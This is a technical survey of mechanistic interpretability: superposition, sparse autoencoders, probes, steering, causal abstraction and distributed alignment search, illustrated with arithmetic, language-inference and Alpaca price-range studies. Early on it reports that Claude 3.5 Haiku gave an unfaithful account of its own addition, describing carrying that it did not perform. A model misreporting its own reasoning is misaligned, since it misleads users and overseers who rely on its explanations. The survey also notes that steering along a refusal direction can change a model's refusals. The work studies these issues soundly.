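# Linking neural network internals to human concepts with causal abstraction, symbolic layers and knowledge graphs

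## Activations, concepts and causal models: the background

A generative neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, computes with long lists of numbers. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to connect these computations to the concepts, rules and causes people use to explain things. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of it that studies the computation inside a network as well as its inputs and outputs. Some researchers propose an algorithm in human terms and test whether the network carries it out. Others attach readable parts to the network, such as named concepts, logical rules or a database of facts.

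A language model's description of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation that produced it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, answers 95 when asked for 36+59. When asked how it got the answer, it writes that it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computation and found two parallel paths through the network instead. One path estimated the sum at about 92 by adding something near 36 to something near 60. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

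The written explanation gives a correct method for adding, but the model used a different one. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it describes the computation that produced the output, so this one was unfaithful. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests this is probably because the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people had written, but developed its own way of adding separately in training.

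The raw record of the computation would not have helped the user much either. It consists of thousands of unlabelled numbers per step, and "about 92" appears nowhere among them. Lindsey and colleagues reached that description partly by recording activity on 10,000 sums, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and looking for patterns. Their result does not settle how language models add in general. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) lists rival accounts, including one in which a model places numbers on a helix and adds them by rotation, and concludes that there is still no unified understanding.

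### Inside a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Most current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small model by present standards, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A hidden state, or activation, is the vector at one layer and one token position. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output.

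Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a block called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position. Both add their results to the hidden state and leave what was there in place:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

A hidden state in a middle layer is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. This makes transformers unusually convenient to study, because researchers can split the sum into its parts and examine what each one does.

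### Why one neuron rarely means one thing

A concept is a unit of meaning that a person recognises and can name, such as "birth city" or "sarcasm". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any reusable unit of information, including units that humans have no words for. Most neurons, the single coordinates of a layer, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. The simplest mapping, one neuron for each concept, therefore does not hold for most neurons.

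The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a direction, or some other component of the hidden state, that researchers propose as a unit of meaning. In the standard picture, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, set out formally, the hidden state is a weighted sum

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

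where each w is the direction of a feature and each f says how strongly that feature is present. If there are more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, and reading one feature picks up some of its neighbours.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, illustrates this with five features in a plane, their directions 72° apart like the corners of a pentagon. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, measuring along direction 1 gives 1 + cos 72°, or about 1.31, instead of the true value of 1. If only feature 1 is present, measuring along either neighbouring direction gives about 0.31, although those features are absent. A threshold can discard readings that small, so the scheme works as long as few features are active at once. The number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the dimension, so higher-dimensional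 spaces have far more room for features.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point to work showing that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Shi and colleagues add a simpler case, in which features are at right angles to one another but not aligned with the neurons' axes. In both cases, there is still reason to look for directions rather than neurons. Directions are also an approximation, since some concepts seem to lie along curved surfaces in the space of hidden states.

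### Sparse autoencoders and steering

An outsider can record a network's hidden states, but the feature directions do not come with the model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover them. It is a second network, which researchers train on a large collection of hidden states from one place in the first. Its encoder turns a hidden state h into a longer list z:

z = σ(W_in h + b)

where σ is typically a function that sets negative numbers to zero. If z is sixteen times as long as h, the 4,096 numbers of LLaMA-3.1-8B become 65,536 candidate features. The decoder then rebuilds the hidden state, ĥ = W_out z. Each column of the matrix W_out is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of z gives the amount of it. Training minimises, on average over the collection,

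‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original hidden state and the rebuilt one. The right-hand term is the sparsity loss, which adds up the sizes of the entries of z, and λ sets its weight relative to the reconstruction loss. The sum of sizes replaces a more direct penalty, the number of active features, because a count has zero slope almost everywhere and gradient descent needs a slope to follow. However, the SAE could lower the sum without becoming any sparser by shrinking all the entries of z and lengthening the columns of W_out to compensate. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of every column at one.

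The result is a hidden state rewritten as a few active features from a large dictionary. The features have no names at first, so people or another language model label each one by looking at the texts on which it is most active. For the addition study, Lindsey and colleagues used a model related to the SAE that imitates what the MLP layers compute, with 30 million features in total. Levine stresses that it is a separate question whether such features belong to the network or are only a convenient set of coordinates for describing it.

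A direction is also a handle. Steering means adding a multiple of it to the hidden state during the forward pass, or taking it away, in order to change the output:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the direction and α is the steering strength. We can get v from an SAE or by averaging hidden states. To find a direction for refusal, for example, researchers average the hidden states on requests that a model refuses and on matched requests that it answers, then take the difference between the two averages. Barez and colleagues report that interventions along this direction can strongly change a model's tendency to refuse, without retraining. They also call steering brittle, because a direction that works for one model or task may not work for another.

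### Reading information out, and showing that the network uses it

Researchers also use a simpler tool called a probe. It is a small classifier, often a single direction, that they train to predict a property from the hidden state, such as whether a review is positive or a sentence is true. High accuracy shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one could work out the word from the ripples, even though the pond makes no use of it. On the philosophical account they follow, an activation pattern represents something only if it carries information about it, influences behaviour in a way that fits the task, and can be wrong about it. Standard probing provides evidence only about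 the first condition.

Recent measurements show that the distinction matters in practice. For truthfulness and sentiment in three language models, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a continuous range of directions from the plain difference between the two class averages to a version corrected for how widely examples scatter within each class, which detects the concept better. They compared the directions at the same side effect on unrelated text, so that none could score better merely by disturbing the model more. Steering worked best nearer the plain difference and probing nearer the corrected version in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) gives a reason for this difference. When its experiments removed from probes the directions along which a change has little effect on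 later computation, steering improved substantially and detection stayed largely intact. Part of a good probe's direction may therefore reflect structure that has little influence on the output.

Researchers test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing something inside the network and checking whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. The crudest method is ablation, which switches a component off. But switching off a polysemantic neuron disturbs several concepts at once. Activation patching is more selective. A researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is", saves part of the hidden states, and puts that part into a run on "The capital of Germany is". If the answer moves from Berlin towards Paris, the patched part carried information that the model uses.

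Lindsey and colleagues tested their findings in a similar way. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in a journal citation where the model had to supply the year of volume 36. When they replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which ends in 8, as the sum of 9 and 9 does. In another test, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model uses the state to find the capital, although they also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin operating in parallel. These examples are selected successes, and the researchers estimated that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

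### Causal models

To say what an intervention should do, one needs a precise statement of the hypothesis. A structural causal model provides it. It consists of variables and, for each variable, an equation that computes it from its direct causes; values from outside the model enter as inputs. Take the carrying procedure for 36+59, with the tens digits 3 and 5 held fixed. Three variables suffice:

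- U, the sum of the ones digits: U = 6 + 9 = 15
- C, the carry: C = 1 if U is at least 10, otherwise 0
- T, the tens digit of the answer: T = 3 + 5 + C = 9

An intervention replaces one equation with a chosen value and leaves the others alone. If we set C to 0, T becomes 8. U is still 15, so the last digit is still 5, and the answer is 85. If we instead observed that C was 0 in an ordinary sum, we could infer that the ones digits came to less than ten. Setting C to 0 gives us no information about them. Similarly, in Levine's example, seeing smoke raises the probability of a fire, but switching on a smoke machine need not. Influence also runs in only one direction, so forcing T to 8 would change neither C nor U.

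If the model's explanation that it carries is faithful, some part of the hidden state represents C, and resetting that part should turn 95 into 85. The two-path account can also be written as a causal model, with a rough sum R, a last digit L, and an answer equal to the number nearest R that ends in L. Both causal models give 95 for 36+59, but they differ in which interventions are possible and what those interventions should do. The two-path model has no carry to reset, while setting its R to about 62 should give 65. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, contains a fuller version of the carrying model, with variables for every digit, and uses interventions to look for the carry inside a Llama model. A small causal model proposed as a description of what a network computes is called a high-level model. Causal abstraction holds between the two when interventions on the high-level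 model and matching interventions on the network have matching effects.

### Symbols, rules and knowledge graphs

Other hybrids start from another kind of readable object, the symbolic system, which represents its subject matter with discrete symbols and works on them by explicit rules. For example, if a city lies in a state, and another city is the capital of that state, then the second city is the answer to the Dallas question. MYCIN, a rule-based medical program from the 1970s, included a component for explaining its decisions. Rule-based systems can do so faithfully because, as Barez and colleagues note, they can display the exact rule they executed.

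Rules need facts to work on. An ontology lists the types of thing that may occur and the relations that may hold between them. For example, it might include cities and states, and specify that a city can lie in a state or be the capital of one. A knowledge graph stores particular facts in those terms, each as two entities joined by a relation, such as (Dallas, lies in, Texas) and (Austin, capital of, Texas). From these, the rule derives Austin. If we change the first fact to (Dallas, lies in, California) and add (Sacramento, capital of, California), the rule derives Sacramento. The feature swap in Claude had the same effect, but here anyone can see why by reading the facts and the rule.

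Neuro-symbolic AI aims to combine such systems with neural networks, so that one program can both learn from examples and follow explicit rules. Long before language models, researchers did this by building rules into a network, training it under logical constraints, passing its outputs to a logical reasoner, or extracting rules from it after training. In the 1990s, for example, they translated trained recurrent networks into finite-state automata, which are simple machines that move between a fixed set of states.

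Vectors can also hold symbolic structure. A plain sum of features for 2, 1 and 7 cannot distinguish the sequence 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, examine an older solution, the tensor product representation. It multiplies every entry of the vector for an item by every entry of the vector for its position, and adds up the resulting tables. Multiplying the total by a suitable vector for "second position" returns the item in that position. The researchers built such encodings for small networks that copy or reverse sequences of six symbols. When they substituted these for the networks' own hidden states, the output was correct 99.97% of the time. The fit was looser for simple sentences in larger language models, where the encodings accounted for at least 60% of the variation in the hidden states. The researchers had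 chosen the structure in advance, on material where they already knew what to expect.

### Explaining a finished network, or building readable parts into it

Post hoc methods, which include probes, SAEs and tests of a high-level model, describe a network that has already been trained. They work on models people already use, which is a great advantage, but their descriptions can differ from what the network does. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, drew their diagrams from a substitute network that only approximates Claude, so they had to intervene on Claude itself to check them.

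Interpretability by design changes the network instead. Designers may restrict how many units can be active at once, route the prediction through a layer of named concepts, or hand part of the computation to a rule or a symbolic calculator. If a prediction must pass through a layer with units labelled "birth city" and "occupation", we know in advance that it depends on that layer. But training might make the "birth city" unit encode nationality as well, and if the design leaves another route to the output, information can bypass the interpretable part of the network.

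## Testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm

A small causal model can describe a larger one only if setting its variables has a definite meaning in the larger one. A model that linked heart disease to total cholesterol failed this condition. As Zhang (2024) recounts in *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, experiments indicated that raising total cholesterol could both increase and decrease the risk of heart disease. Total cholesterol combines two kinds, LDL and HDL, which have different effects on the heart, so raising the total can mean several different interventions, and the result depends on which kind goes up. Rubenstein and colleagues used this example in 2017 to motivate a formal test of whether two causal models are consistent. Beckers and Halpern built on that test, and researchers have since applied their 2019 definition of constructive abstraction to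 neural networks.

### Two causal models and a map between them

A neural network is a causal model. Its variables are the neurons, and its weights determine the equations that compute each neuron from earlier ones. Researchers can read and set every number exactly, so they don't have to estimate these equations. The proposed algorithm is a much smaller causal model, and an alignment map connects the two. The map sorts the network's neurons into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the algorithm and one for the neurons that match no variable. For each variable, the map also has a function that converts its group's activations into a value of that variable.

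Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, write the requirement as one equation:

τ(Solve(Lᵢ)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the high-level model, and i is an intervention that sets one or more whole groups of neurons. Solve gives the values of all variables under the intervention. The function τ translates the network's values into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates the intervention. On the left, we intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and carry it out in the algorithm. H is a constructive abstraction of L under this map if the two sides agree for every intervention the map covers.

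A small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand meets this requirement exactly. Its input is two pairs of shapes, each shape a triangle, a square or a pentagon, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm computes Y₁, whether the first pair matches, then Y₂, whether the second does, and then whether Y₁ equals Y₂. Four neurons in the first hidden layer stand for Y₁ and the other four for Y₂, and the map leaves out the second hidden layer. The Y₁ neurons are all zero when the shapes match. When the shapes differ, the neurons can have any of several patterns, all of which the map translates as "false". There are 81 possible inputs. The network and the algorithm agree in all 81² = 6,561 cases where the network runs on one input and Y₁ gets its value from another, and in all 81³ = 531,441 cases where Y₁ and Y₂ get their values from two further inputs.

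A trained network does not come with such a map. When the researchers trained the same kind of network on the task, they could not tell from its weights whether it followed the algorithm. They found a matching structure only after learning a rotation of its hidden states.

### Swapping one intermediate result

The definition is hard to apply directly to a trained network because a group of neurons can take infinitely many values, and most of them have no obvious translation into the algorithm's variables. For example, it is unclear what a random vector would mean as a value of "the first pair matches". Interchange interventions avoid this problem by using only values that real inputs produce. As in activation patching, we take the part of the hidden state that supposedly stands for a variable from a run on one input, the source, and put it into a run on another, the base. We also run the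 algorithm on the base input, with the variable set to the value it has on the source input. If the network carries out the algorithm, the two outputs should be the same.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* illustrates the method with a network that adds three digits, a, b and c. The hypothesis might be that the network computes S = a + b and then S + c, and that a certain site in the network holds S. To test this, we can run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but replace the site's value with the one it has on a source input, (4, 5, 7). On the source, S is 9, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If the site held b + c instead, the swap would bring in 5 + 7 = 12, the network would add the base's a, which is 1, and the output would be 13. Without the swap, both algorithms give the same sum for every input, including 6 for the base and 16 for the source, so ordinary testing couldn't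 distinguish them.

The choice of pair matters. If the source values are a′, b′ and c′, a site that holds a + b gives a′ + b′ + c after the swap, and one that holds b + c gives a + b′ + c′. These totals are equal whenever a and c change by the same amount. In the original illustration, the source is (4, 5, 6), so a and c both increase by 3 and both hypotheses give 12. That pair cannot distinguish the two hypotheses, which is why the method requires many pairs.

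Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) summarises the results:

IIA = E_{i∼P} 1[ out(τ(Solve(Lᵢ))) = out(Solve(H_ω(i))) ]

The bracket is 1 if the network's translated output equals the algorithm's output, and 0 otherwise. E is the average over interventions drawn from a distribution P. In practice, researchers usually run a set of base–source pairs and report the share on which the outputs agree. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is just the share of ordinary inputs on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

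For three digits there are a million ordered pairs of inputs, few enough to work out what different sites would score if we tested each for S = a + b:

| What the site holds | Output for base (1, 2, 3), source (4, 5, 7) | IIA over all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 100% |
| b + c | 13 | 6.7% |
| a + b + c | 16 | 10% |
| a + b, but the network makes no use of it | 6 | 6.7% |

Geiger and colleagues construct a network of the kind in the last row. Given an input (i, j, k), it computes i + j, i + j + k and k side by side, and copies only i + j + k to the output. A probe can read i + j from this network perfectly, but swapping that value has no effect on the output.

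The wrong sites score above zero because the outputs sometimes agree by coincidence. Such coincidences are rare here, since the sum can take 28 different values, but they are common in tasks with only two or three possible answers. They are especially common if many swaps should leave the answer unchanged, because a site with no effect on the output passes all of those. An IIA of 70% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what an unrelated site would score. IIA is also weaker than the full definition, since it compares only outputs and not the intermediate variables. Later proofs show that a flexible enough alignment map can pass the test trivially.

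### The 2021 study of natural language inference

Zhang credits Geiger and colleagues with the first application of causal abstraction to interpreting AI models. Their 2021 study was about natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The study's sentence pairs come from templates that contain quantifiers, negations and modifiers. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread".

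A symbolic algorithm had generated the correct labels for the task. It lines up the two sentences and works up a tree from words to phrases, recording at each point the relation between the phrase in one sentence and its counterpart in the other, such as that "odd book" entails "book". At the top of the tree is the relation between the whole sentences. The researchers trained two networks on the same task. BERT, a 12-layer transformer that had already learned from general text, reached 88% on a difficult test set. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence in sequence, started from random weights and reached 46%. Because the algorithm had produced the labels, the obvious hypothesis was that BERT had succeeded by learning something like its tree.

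They tested it one piece at a time, writing a simplified algorithm for each of 13 words and phrases. Each algorithm had a single intermediate variable, the relation between the two versions of that word or phrase. For the object noun phrase, the base could be "some baker reads some odd book" followed by "some baker reads some book", and the source could be "every professor sells no chair" followed by "every professor sells no wooden chair". In both pairs, the first sentence entails the second, but the first object phrase is narrower than the second in the base and broader in the source. If we give the base the source's relation, its label should become neutral, because reading some book does not entail reading some odd book. A network could not get this right by copying the source's answer, which is entailment.

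For each variable, the researchers tried dozens of sites in BERT: the hidden states at each of the 12 layers for the words of the phrase in both sentences and for two special marker tokens. At every site, they performed the swap for all one million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples that the network labelled correctly.

They did not expect the equation to hold for all of them, so they looked for the largest set of examples on which it always held. It had to hold for every pair in the set, with either example as the base and the other as the source. At least one swap also had to be one that should change the label, to exclude sites where swaps have no effect. In BERT, the largest such set for the object noun phrase contained 38.3% of the 1,000 examples, using the fourth-layer hidden state above the adjective position of the first sentence's object. For the other 12 variables, the figure ranged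 from 5.5% for the subject noun to 21.4% for negation. In the LSTM, it was 0.7% for the object noun phrase and no more than 2.5% for any variable.

The contrast with the LSTM is the most convincing part of this evidence, because the LSTM had not learned the task and the same search found almost nothing in it. But the researchers picked out the consistent examples after seeing the results, and chose the best of many sites, so the 38.3% does not mean that the algorithm would correctly predict 38% of swaps on new sentences. Most of the sample was also outside the consistent set.

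They also tested the structure of the hypothesis by changing which words feed into the intermediate variable. The object noun phrase depends on four words, an adjective and a noun from each sentence. Every version with one word added, or with one or two removed, gave a smaller set. Some of the differences were large, but adding the subject noun of the first sentence gave 37.2%, only 11 examples fewer than the original. These results are weak evidence that the variable depends on exactly those four words, but better evidence against the versions that scored under 20%.

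The researchers trained probes to predict the relation between the object noun phrases, and compared their accuracy with that of similar probes trained on a control task with random labels. Both the accuracy and the comparison indicated that nearly all the sites examined contained the relation. But swaps that changed the output agreed with the algorithm at only a few sites. BERT therefore seems to use the relation at only a few of the sites that contain it.

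### Changing part of a variable

The 2021 method swaps a whole hidden state at one position, but a feature is usually only one direction within that state. Geiger and colleagues therefore extended the theory in 2025 to a broader class of interventions.

A hard intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value, as in setting the carry to 0. A soft intervention replaces it with a different equation. The new kind, which they call an interventional, is a rule that takes the old equation and returns a new one. Their example is fixing a single digit of a number. If a variable's equation gives 347 and we fix the tens digit at 9, the variable becomes 397; if the equation gives 512, it becomes 592. The rest of the number still depends on whatever the model was computing. The equivalent for a hidden state h and a direction v of length 1 is

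h′ = h + (c − v·h)v

which sets the reading along v to c and leaves everything at right angles to v as it was. If c is the reading from a source input, this is an interchange intervention on one feature. Steering with h + αv, by contrast, adds the same amount whatever the reading was before.

Most rules of this general kind do not isolate a part of the network, so the theory adds two conditions. Setting two different parts must give the same result in either order, and setting the same part twice must have the same effect as the last setting alone. Fixing digits meets both conditions, but flipping a bit fails the second because flipping it twice restores the original value.

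Directions at right angles also meet the conditions, but features in superposition generally do not. For example, two neighboring features in Levine's pentagon have directions 72° apart. If we start from a hidden state of zero and set feature 1 to 0 and then feature 2 to 1, their readings are 0.31 and 1. In the opposite order, they are 0 and 0.90. Because the order matters, these features are not separate variables in the sense the theory requires, even if each has a suitable name.

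### Degrees of faithfulness

Exact abstraction either holds or fails, and trained networks rarely satisfy it. Geiger and colleagues therefore define a graded version that leaves open how to measure the similarity between the two sides of the equation, which interventions to try, and how to summarise the results. IIA is the case that scores similarity as 1 for matching outputs and 0 otherwise, then averages the scores.

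The choice of error measure can change how accurate a proposed algorithm appears. One example compares ordinary addition with an algorithm that rounds both numbers down to a multiple of ten before adding them. For 36 + 59, the algorithm gives 30 + 50 = 80, while the true sum, 95, rounds down to 90. The algorithm is off by ten whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which they do in 45 of the 100 combinations. The average error is therefore 4.5, the worst error is 10, and the share of exact matches is 55%. Someone who wanted to rely on the description for safety might care most about the worst case, which an average would hide.

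### Other methods in the same terms

The 2025 paper then expresses a range of existing methods as tests of causal abstraction. This shows what hypothesis each method tests, often a narrower one than its results seem to suggest.

Activation patching is usually an interchange intervention on the network alone, with no algorithm to compare it with. Researchers often use it to measure how much of an input's effect passes through a given site. Let x be the base input, x′ the source and Z the site. The total effect is the change in output when we replace x with x′ everywhere. The indirect effect is the change when we keep x as the input but give Z its value from x′. In the adding network, the total effect of moving from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 7) is 16 − 6 = 10. The indirect effect through the site that holds a + b is 12 − 6 = 6, and the remaining 4 comes from c, which does not pass through that site.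 If the indirect effect equals the total effect for every pair of inputs, the input's whole influence passes through Z. In causal abstraction terms, the high-level model is then the chain input → Z → output. This chain does not show what Z represents, so we also need an algorithm that specifies which value Z should have on each input.

Circuit analysis looks for a small set of connections that is enough for some behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence. Researchers cut all the other connections, for instance by fixing the signals through them at their average values, and check whether the behaviour survives. The corresponding high-level model has an input X, an output Y and a switch Z, which is normally 0. Its equation for Y is:

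- if Z = 0, Y is the network's ordinary output for X
- if Z = 1 and X is an input on which the behaviour is defined, Y is the output that the behaviour requires
- if Z = 1 and X is any other input, Y is undefined

The map ω maps "cut the other connections" to "set Z to 1", and τ assigns Z the value 0 only if the affected parts of the network have the values that the input would normally give them. The three-variable model is an exact abstraction of the network if and only if the circuit preserves the behaviour when the other connections are cut. A successful circuit analysis therefore establishes that the circuit's connections are sufficient for the behaviour. It does not show what the circuit computes along the way, because the high-level model has no variable for a carry, a state or a noun phrase.

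The encoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) translates hidden states into new variables, and the decoder translates them back. The translation is exact only if the decoder rebuilds every hidden state perfectly, which Geiger and colleagues note never happens in practice. Even with perfect reconstruction, if the dictionary has more features than the hidden state has dimensions, changing one feature and leaving the rest alone may give a combination that the encoder could not produce from any hidden state. An SAE supplies only candidate variables, so someone still has to propose an algorithm, match features to the algorithm's variables and test the match by swapping.

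Steering fits the framework if ω translates steering interventions instead of interchange interventions, but this tests something different. Adding a large vector can push a hidden state to values that no input would produce. Steering can even work along a direction on which all inputs have the same value. An interchange intervention would change nothing there, because the base and source are identical along that direction. Such a direction gives control over the output, but it cannot explain why the network treats one input differently from another. A successful interchange test does provide a way to control the network, and researchers have also turned it into a training objective.

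Zhang's survey criticises the theory as still incomplete and mostly a formalisation of existing methods. That is a fair description of these translations, none of which finds anything new inside a network. They are useful in practice because a researcher who reports a circuit or a steering direction can now state exactly which high-level model the experiment supports and see which variables that model leaves out.

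## Finding where a network stores a variable of the algorithm

An interchange intervention needs a site, and in a trained network whole neurons rarely provide one. Take the network that adds three digits by computing S = a + b and then S + c. Suppose one of its layers has two neurons with the values

n₁ = (S + c)/√2 and n₂ = (S − c)/√2

The base input (1, 2, 3) has S = 3 and c = 3, and the source input (4, 5, 7) has S = 9 and c = 7. Replacing the base's S with the source's should produce 9 + 3 = 12, but neither neuron holds S. The output is √2 · n₁, so swapping the first neuron gives the source's total, 16. Swapping only the second leaves the output at 6, and swapping both gives 16.

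The swap works if we first change coordinates. Rotating the axes by 45° gives (n₁ + n₂)/√2 = S and (n₁ − n₂)/√2 = c. In these coordinates the base is (3, 3). Replacing S gives (9, 3), and rotating back gives n₁ = 12/√2 and n₂ = 6/√2, so the output is 12. Only n₁ affects the output, and n₂ just helps to tell S and c apart. The swap succeeds even though nothing after this layer uses S as a separate quantity, so passing the test does not show that later layers use a variable that way.

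### Distributed alignment search

Earlier studies tried one group of neurons after another. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, replaced this with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the rotation by gradient descent. It works as follows:

1. Choose a variable of the algorithm, a layer and token position in the network, and a number of dimensions k. Freeze the network's weights, so that training cannot teach it the algorithm.
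2. Start with k random directions of length 1, all at right angles to one another. They form the columns of a matrix R.
3. Run the network on a base and a source input, and record the hidden states h_b and h_s. Replace the base's hidden state with h′ = h_b + R(Rᵀh_s − Rᵀh_b). Here Rᵀ reads the k coordinates and R writes their change back. Everything at right angles to the k directions keeps its base value.
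4. Let the network finish its forward pass from h′. Run the algorithm on the base too, with the variable set to its source value. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the algorithm's answer.
5. Adjust R to lower the average loss over many pairs, keeping its columns at right angles.
6. Measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that give the algorithm's answer, on pairs held back from training.

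The original version learns a full orthogonal matrix, uses it to rotate the hidden state, and swaps k of the rotated coordinates. Keeping only the k columns for those coordinates gives the same intervention.

In the two-neuron example, k is 1 and R is a single direction. If R points along the first neuron's axis, the output for our pair is 16. At 22.5° from that axis the output is about 15.2, and at 45° it is 12. Because the output changes gradually as the direction turns, gradient descent can be used to search for the direction. One pair is not enough to identify it, however, because a direction at −33.7° also gives 12.

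Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a small network trained on the same task as the hand-built one, comparing two pairs of objects. DAS located both intermediate results (whether each pair matches) with 100% IIA, while no set of whole neurons they tried exceeded 73%. These figures come from the training pairs, so they show that a rotation that fits those pairs exists, but are weaker evidence about new ones.

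They also looked inside the subspaces they found. In a BERT model trained to compare sentences that differ in one word, one subspace appeared to store whether the first word entails the second, again with an IIA of 100%. But a second rotation could split it into parts that held the identities of the two words, with an IIA of 97–98%. BERT had apparently stored the two words separately, and the relation could be worked out from them later. The label "entailment" therefore fitted the results of the swaps but not what the subspace contained. The same check on the equality network gave an IIA of about 51%, close to chance, so that network did seem to store the relation itself.

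### The Alpaca study

DAS still required researchers to choose k by hand. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) made the boundaries of the subspace trainable too, and applied the method to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. Alpaca is small and old by current standards, but this was the first use of causal abstraction on a large general-purpose language model.

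The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and otherwise no. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The researchers wrote four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly and searched for an intermediate variable of each:

| Proposed intermediate variable | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
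| Is it above the lower limit, and is it below the upper one? (two variables) | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The pair of limits, as one unit | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The two algorithms that use boundary checks fit much better, and they are compatible, since the simpler one leaves out one of the checks. The best sites were around layer 10, at tokens shortly after the price in the prompt, and the results reappeared later at the final token. Each variable needed only 5–10% of the hidden state's dimensions.

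This search has a lot of freedom because the rotation matrix contains 16.8 million numbers. When the researchers ran it on a model with random weights, it reached an IIA of 0.69, about the same as always giving the most common answer, but that alignment fell to 0 when they changed the prompts. Alpaca's alignments transferred to new prompts. One trained with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 scored 0.95 with limits of $2.51 and $5.51, and alignments for the two checks scored 0.83 when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". I put more weight on these transfer results than on the 0.90, because the search never optimised for them.

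### Comparing methods on the same tasks

Most such studies chose their own tasks, pairs and baselines, which made their scores hard to compare. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, standardizes all three. For each variable, an entrant submits a function that turns hidden states into features, and specifies which features supposedly hold the variable and at which layer and token position. The benchmark discards inputs that the model gets wrong, performs the swaps on fixed pairs, and reports IIA both averaged over layers and at the best layer. The leaderboard uses a private test set so entrants cannot tune their methods to it.

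One of its algorithms answers a multiple-choice question by finding the position of the correct option, then looking up the label at that position. Suppose the base question has the labels A, B, C and D and its second option is correct, while the source question has the labels K, L, M and N and its fourth option is correct. If we replace the base's position with the source's, the answer should change from B to D. If we replace the label instead, the answer should change to N. We can therefore use this one pair to distinguish two variables that we could not distinguish by asking ordinary questions.

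For the position variable in Llama-3.1-8B, on school science questions, DAS averaged 74% across layers and reached 84% in the best layer. Selecting whole neurons gave 69% and 82%, and selecting sparse autoencoder features gave 55% and 67%. The sparse autoencoder features did worse than neurons, even though researchers train sparse autoencoders to find better units than neurons. All three methods used the algorithm's answers to choose features, but only DAS also used them to construct the features. Its lead shows the value of that supervision, though a sparse autoencoder is still useful to someone who has no algorithm to propose.

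*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial further gains from non-linear maps in a competition based on the benchmark. However, the flexibility of these maps also makes the test easier to pass trivially.

### Narrowing the search

DAS tests a site that has already been chosen. To find the right layer, researchers usually train DAS at every layer and for several values of k, which is slow. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) first finds promising sites using swaps that need no training.

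The researchers record how much each swap changes the output. In the adding network, setting S to its source value raises the algorithm's output by 6, and setting c to its source value raises it by 4. Swapping the first neuron raises the network's output by 10, and swapping the second has no effect. The changes across many pairs form a signature for each variable and each site. The researchers then match the two sets of signatures by optimal transport, a method for moving a quantity from one set of places to another with the smallest total penalty. Each variable has a fixed amount of weight to distribute over the sites, and the penalty is high for assigning weight to a site with a very different signature. Irrelevant sites can receive almost no weight. The matching starts with whole layers and continues inside the best ones, where the search can switch to DAS.

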